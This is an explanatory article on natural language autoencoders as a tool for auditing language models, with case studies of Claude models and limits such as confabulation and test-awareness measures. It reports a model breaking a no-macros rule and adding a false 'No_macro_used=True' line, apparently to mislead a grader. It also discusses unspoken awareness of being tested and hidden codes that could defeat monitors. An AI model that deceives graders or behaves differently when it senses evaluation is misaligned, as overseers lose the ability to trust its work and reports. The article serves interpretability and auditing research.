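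An NLA can describe concepts too rare to get their own latent in an SAE. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in the auditing game, agents with an NLA but no training data found the root cause in 12% of runs, while agents with only conversation or SAE tools almost never did. The NLA's training text did not include the Oxford documents.

Some knowledge of the answer did enter the experiment, though. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the documents, so the connection could have come from that training instead of the activation. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had located a reward-model-bias feature. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. This suggests that the descriptions depend on the activation, but also that auditors without the earlier result might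 have picked the wrong layer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also present case studies of Claude Opus 4.6, some of them from its audit before release:

| Case | Known beforehand | What the descriptions suggested | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian to an English prompt | The odd replies | The model had represented the user as a Russian speaker from early in the prompt | They found training data with translated prompts and untranslated replies |
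| The model reports 491 when a tool returns 492 | The behaviour, and that the tool was rigged | The model had worked out 491 before using the tool | They traced the answer through SAE latents |
| A rhyme ending in "rabbit" | An older Claude model had planned the same rhyme | The model had planned "rabbit" at the end of the previous line | They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steered |
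| An even number when the user asks for an odd one | The behaviour, and a system prompt that rewarded even numbers | The model represented even numbers as rewarded | They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered |

The Russian case comes closest to discovery. The researchers knew about the odd replies but not their cause, and the descriptions led them to look for a particular fault in the training data, which they found. They also replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

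For the last two cases, the team passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference between the two vectors. The rhyme changed about half the time, but this could be only because the new direction made the word "mouse" more likely. The number experiment avoids this problem because the edit changed only whether even numbers were rewarded or penalised. The model still gave more odd numbers than it did with a random vector. The original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

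In the tool case, some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "deception" might have reached a more alarming conclusion.

A case from the audit of Mythos Preview has less independent support. The model had been told not to use macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. NLA descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader. The false line is suspicious, but the published account reports no separate test of the model's intention in that transcript.

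### Nuisances in written descriptions

Free text avoids the problem of a missing latent, but much of a description can still be irrelevant to safety. The NLA's training starts from summaries that list whatever would help predict the next words, including grammar, genre and style. In the rhyme case, much of the description was about the poem's form. An auditor therefore has to pick out the relevant phrase, much as an SAE user has to pick out the relevant latent.

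Auditors can also still mistake the topic of a conversation for the model's own state. To measure unspoken awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found it in any of them. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met this criterion, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions had probably captured the topic.

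The same difficulty arose with exam questions. The grader counted the description "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as awareness because it named a benchmark, but not one of an Indian chemistry exam format. But a model could recognise the style of a benchmark question without representing the conversation as a test.

By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The comparison rate on coding transcripts was 4%, but with a sample of only 50, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Grading errors could also inflate the results. Because each transcript has 50 descriptions, a grader that was wrong on just 0.1% of descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The grader agreed with people on 97% of 186 descriptions, but that is too small a check to establish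 such a low error rate.

Experiments that changed the conditions gave better evidence. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering it away lowered the measure. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although some differences were within the noise. These results support using the measure to compare conditions, as the researchers recommend, but not to estimate how often the model is aware of a test. The rewriting may also have removed benchmark formatting, so some of the drop might come from the loss of surface cues.

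A description can also contain false details. The Decoder reports that general claims about the input text were correct about 64% of the time and specific ones about 24%. Claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true, which is why auditors at Anthropic look for recurring themes. But these checks work only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's intentions.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which descriptions from a similar system could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the activations. It also cites Anurin's finding that a reconstructor for one model could still partly use another model's descriptions. This suggests public NLAs mostly summarise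 the input, which an auditor can already read.

In an artificial setting where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that an NLA's reconstruction came to depend on false statements, which worked as a private code between its two halves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy. That test would expose a code based on exact words, but a code based on false statements could pass because the statements keep their meaning when reworded or translated.

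Researchers also disagree about whether more training makes false details more common. The Anthropic team found a roughly constant rate, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The paper proposes an alternative, Flow-NLA, which trains the verbalizer to describe the range of activations that would fit the text instead of a single activation. In three model families, this limited the growth in unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful.

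Testing for nuisances is harder with descriptions than with latents. An auditor can test a latent on a set of counterexamples and then use the same latent on other transcripts. An NLA writes new text for every activation, so an auditor has to test a phrase such as "safety evaluation" by comparing how often it appears when the model is being tested and when a conversation is only about testing.

Auditors can also miss things because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so they can use it on only part of a long transcript. In a test that tempted Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, the 50 sampled descriptions revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own words did. Even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit remark about being tested did not mention testing.
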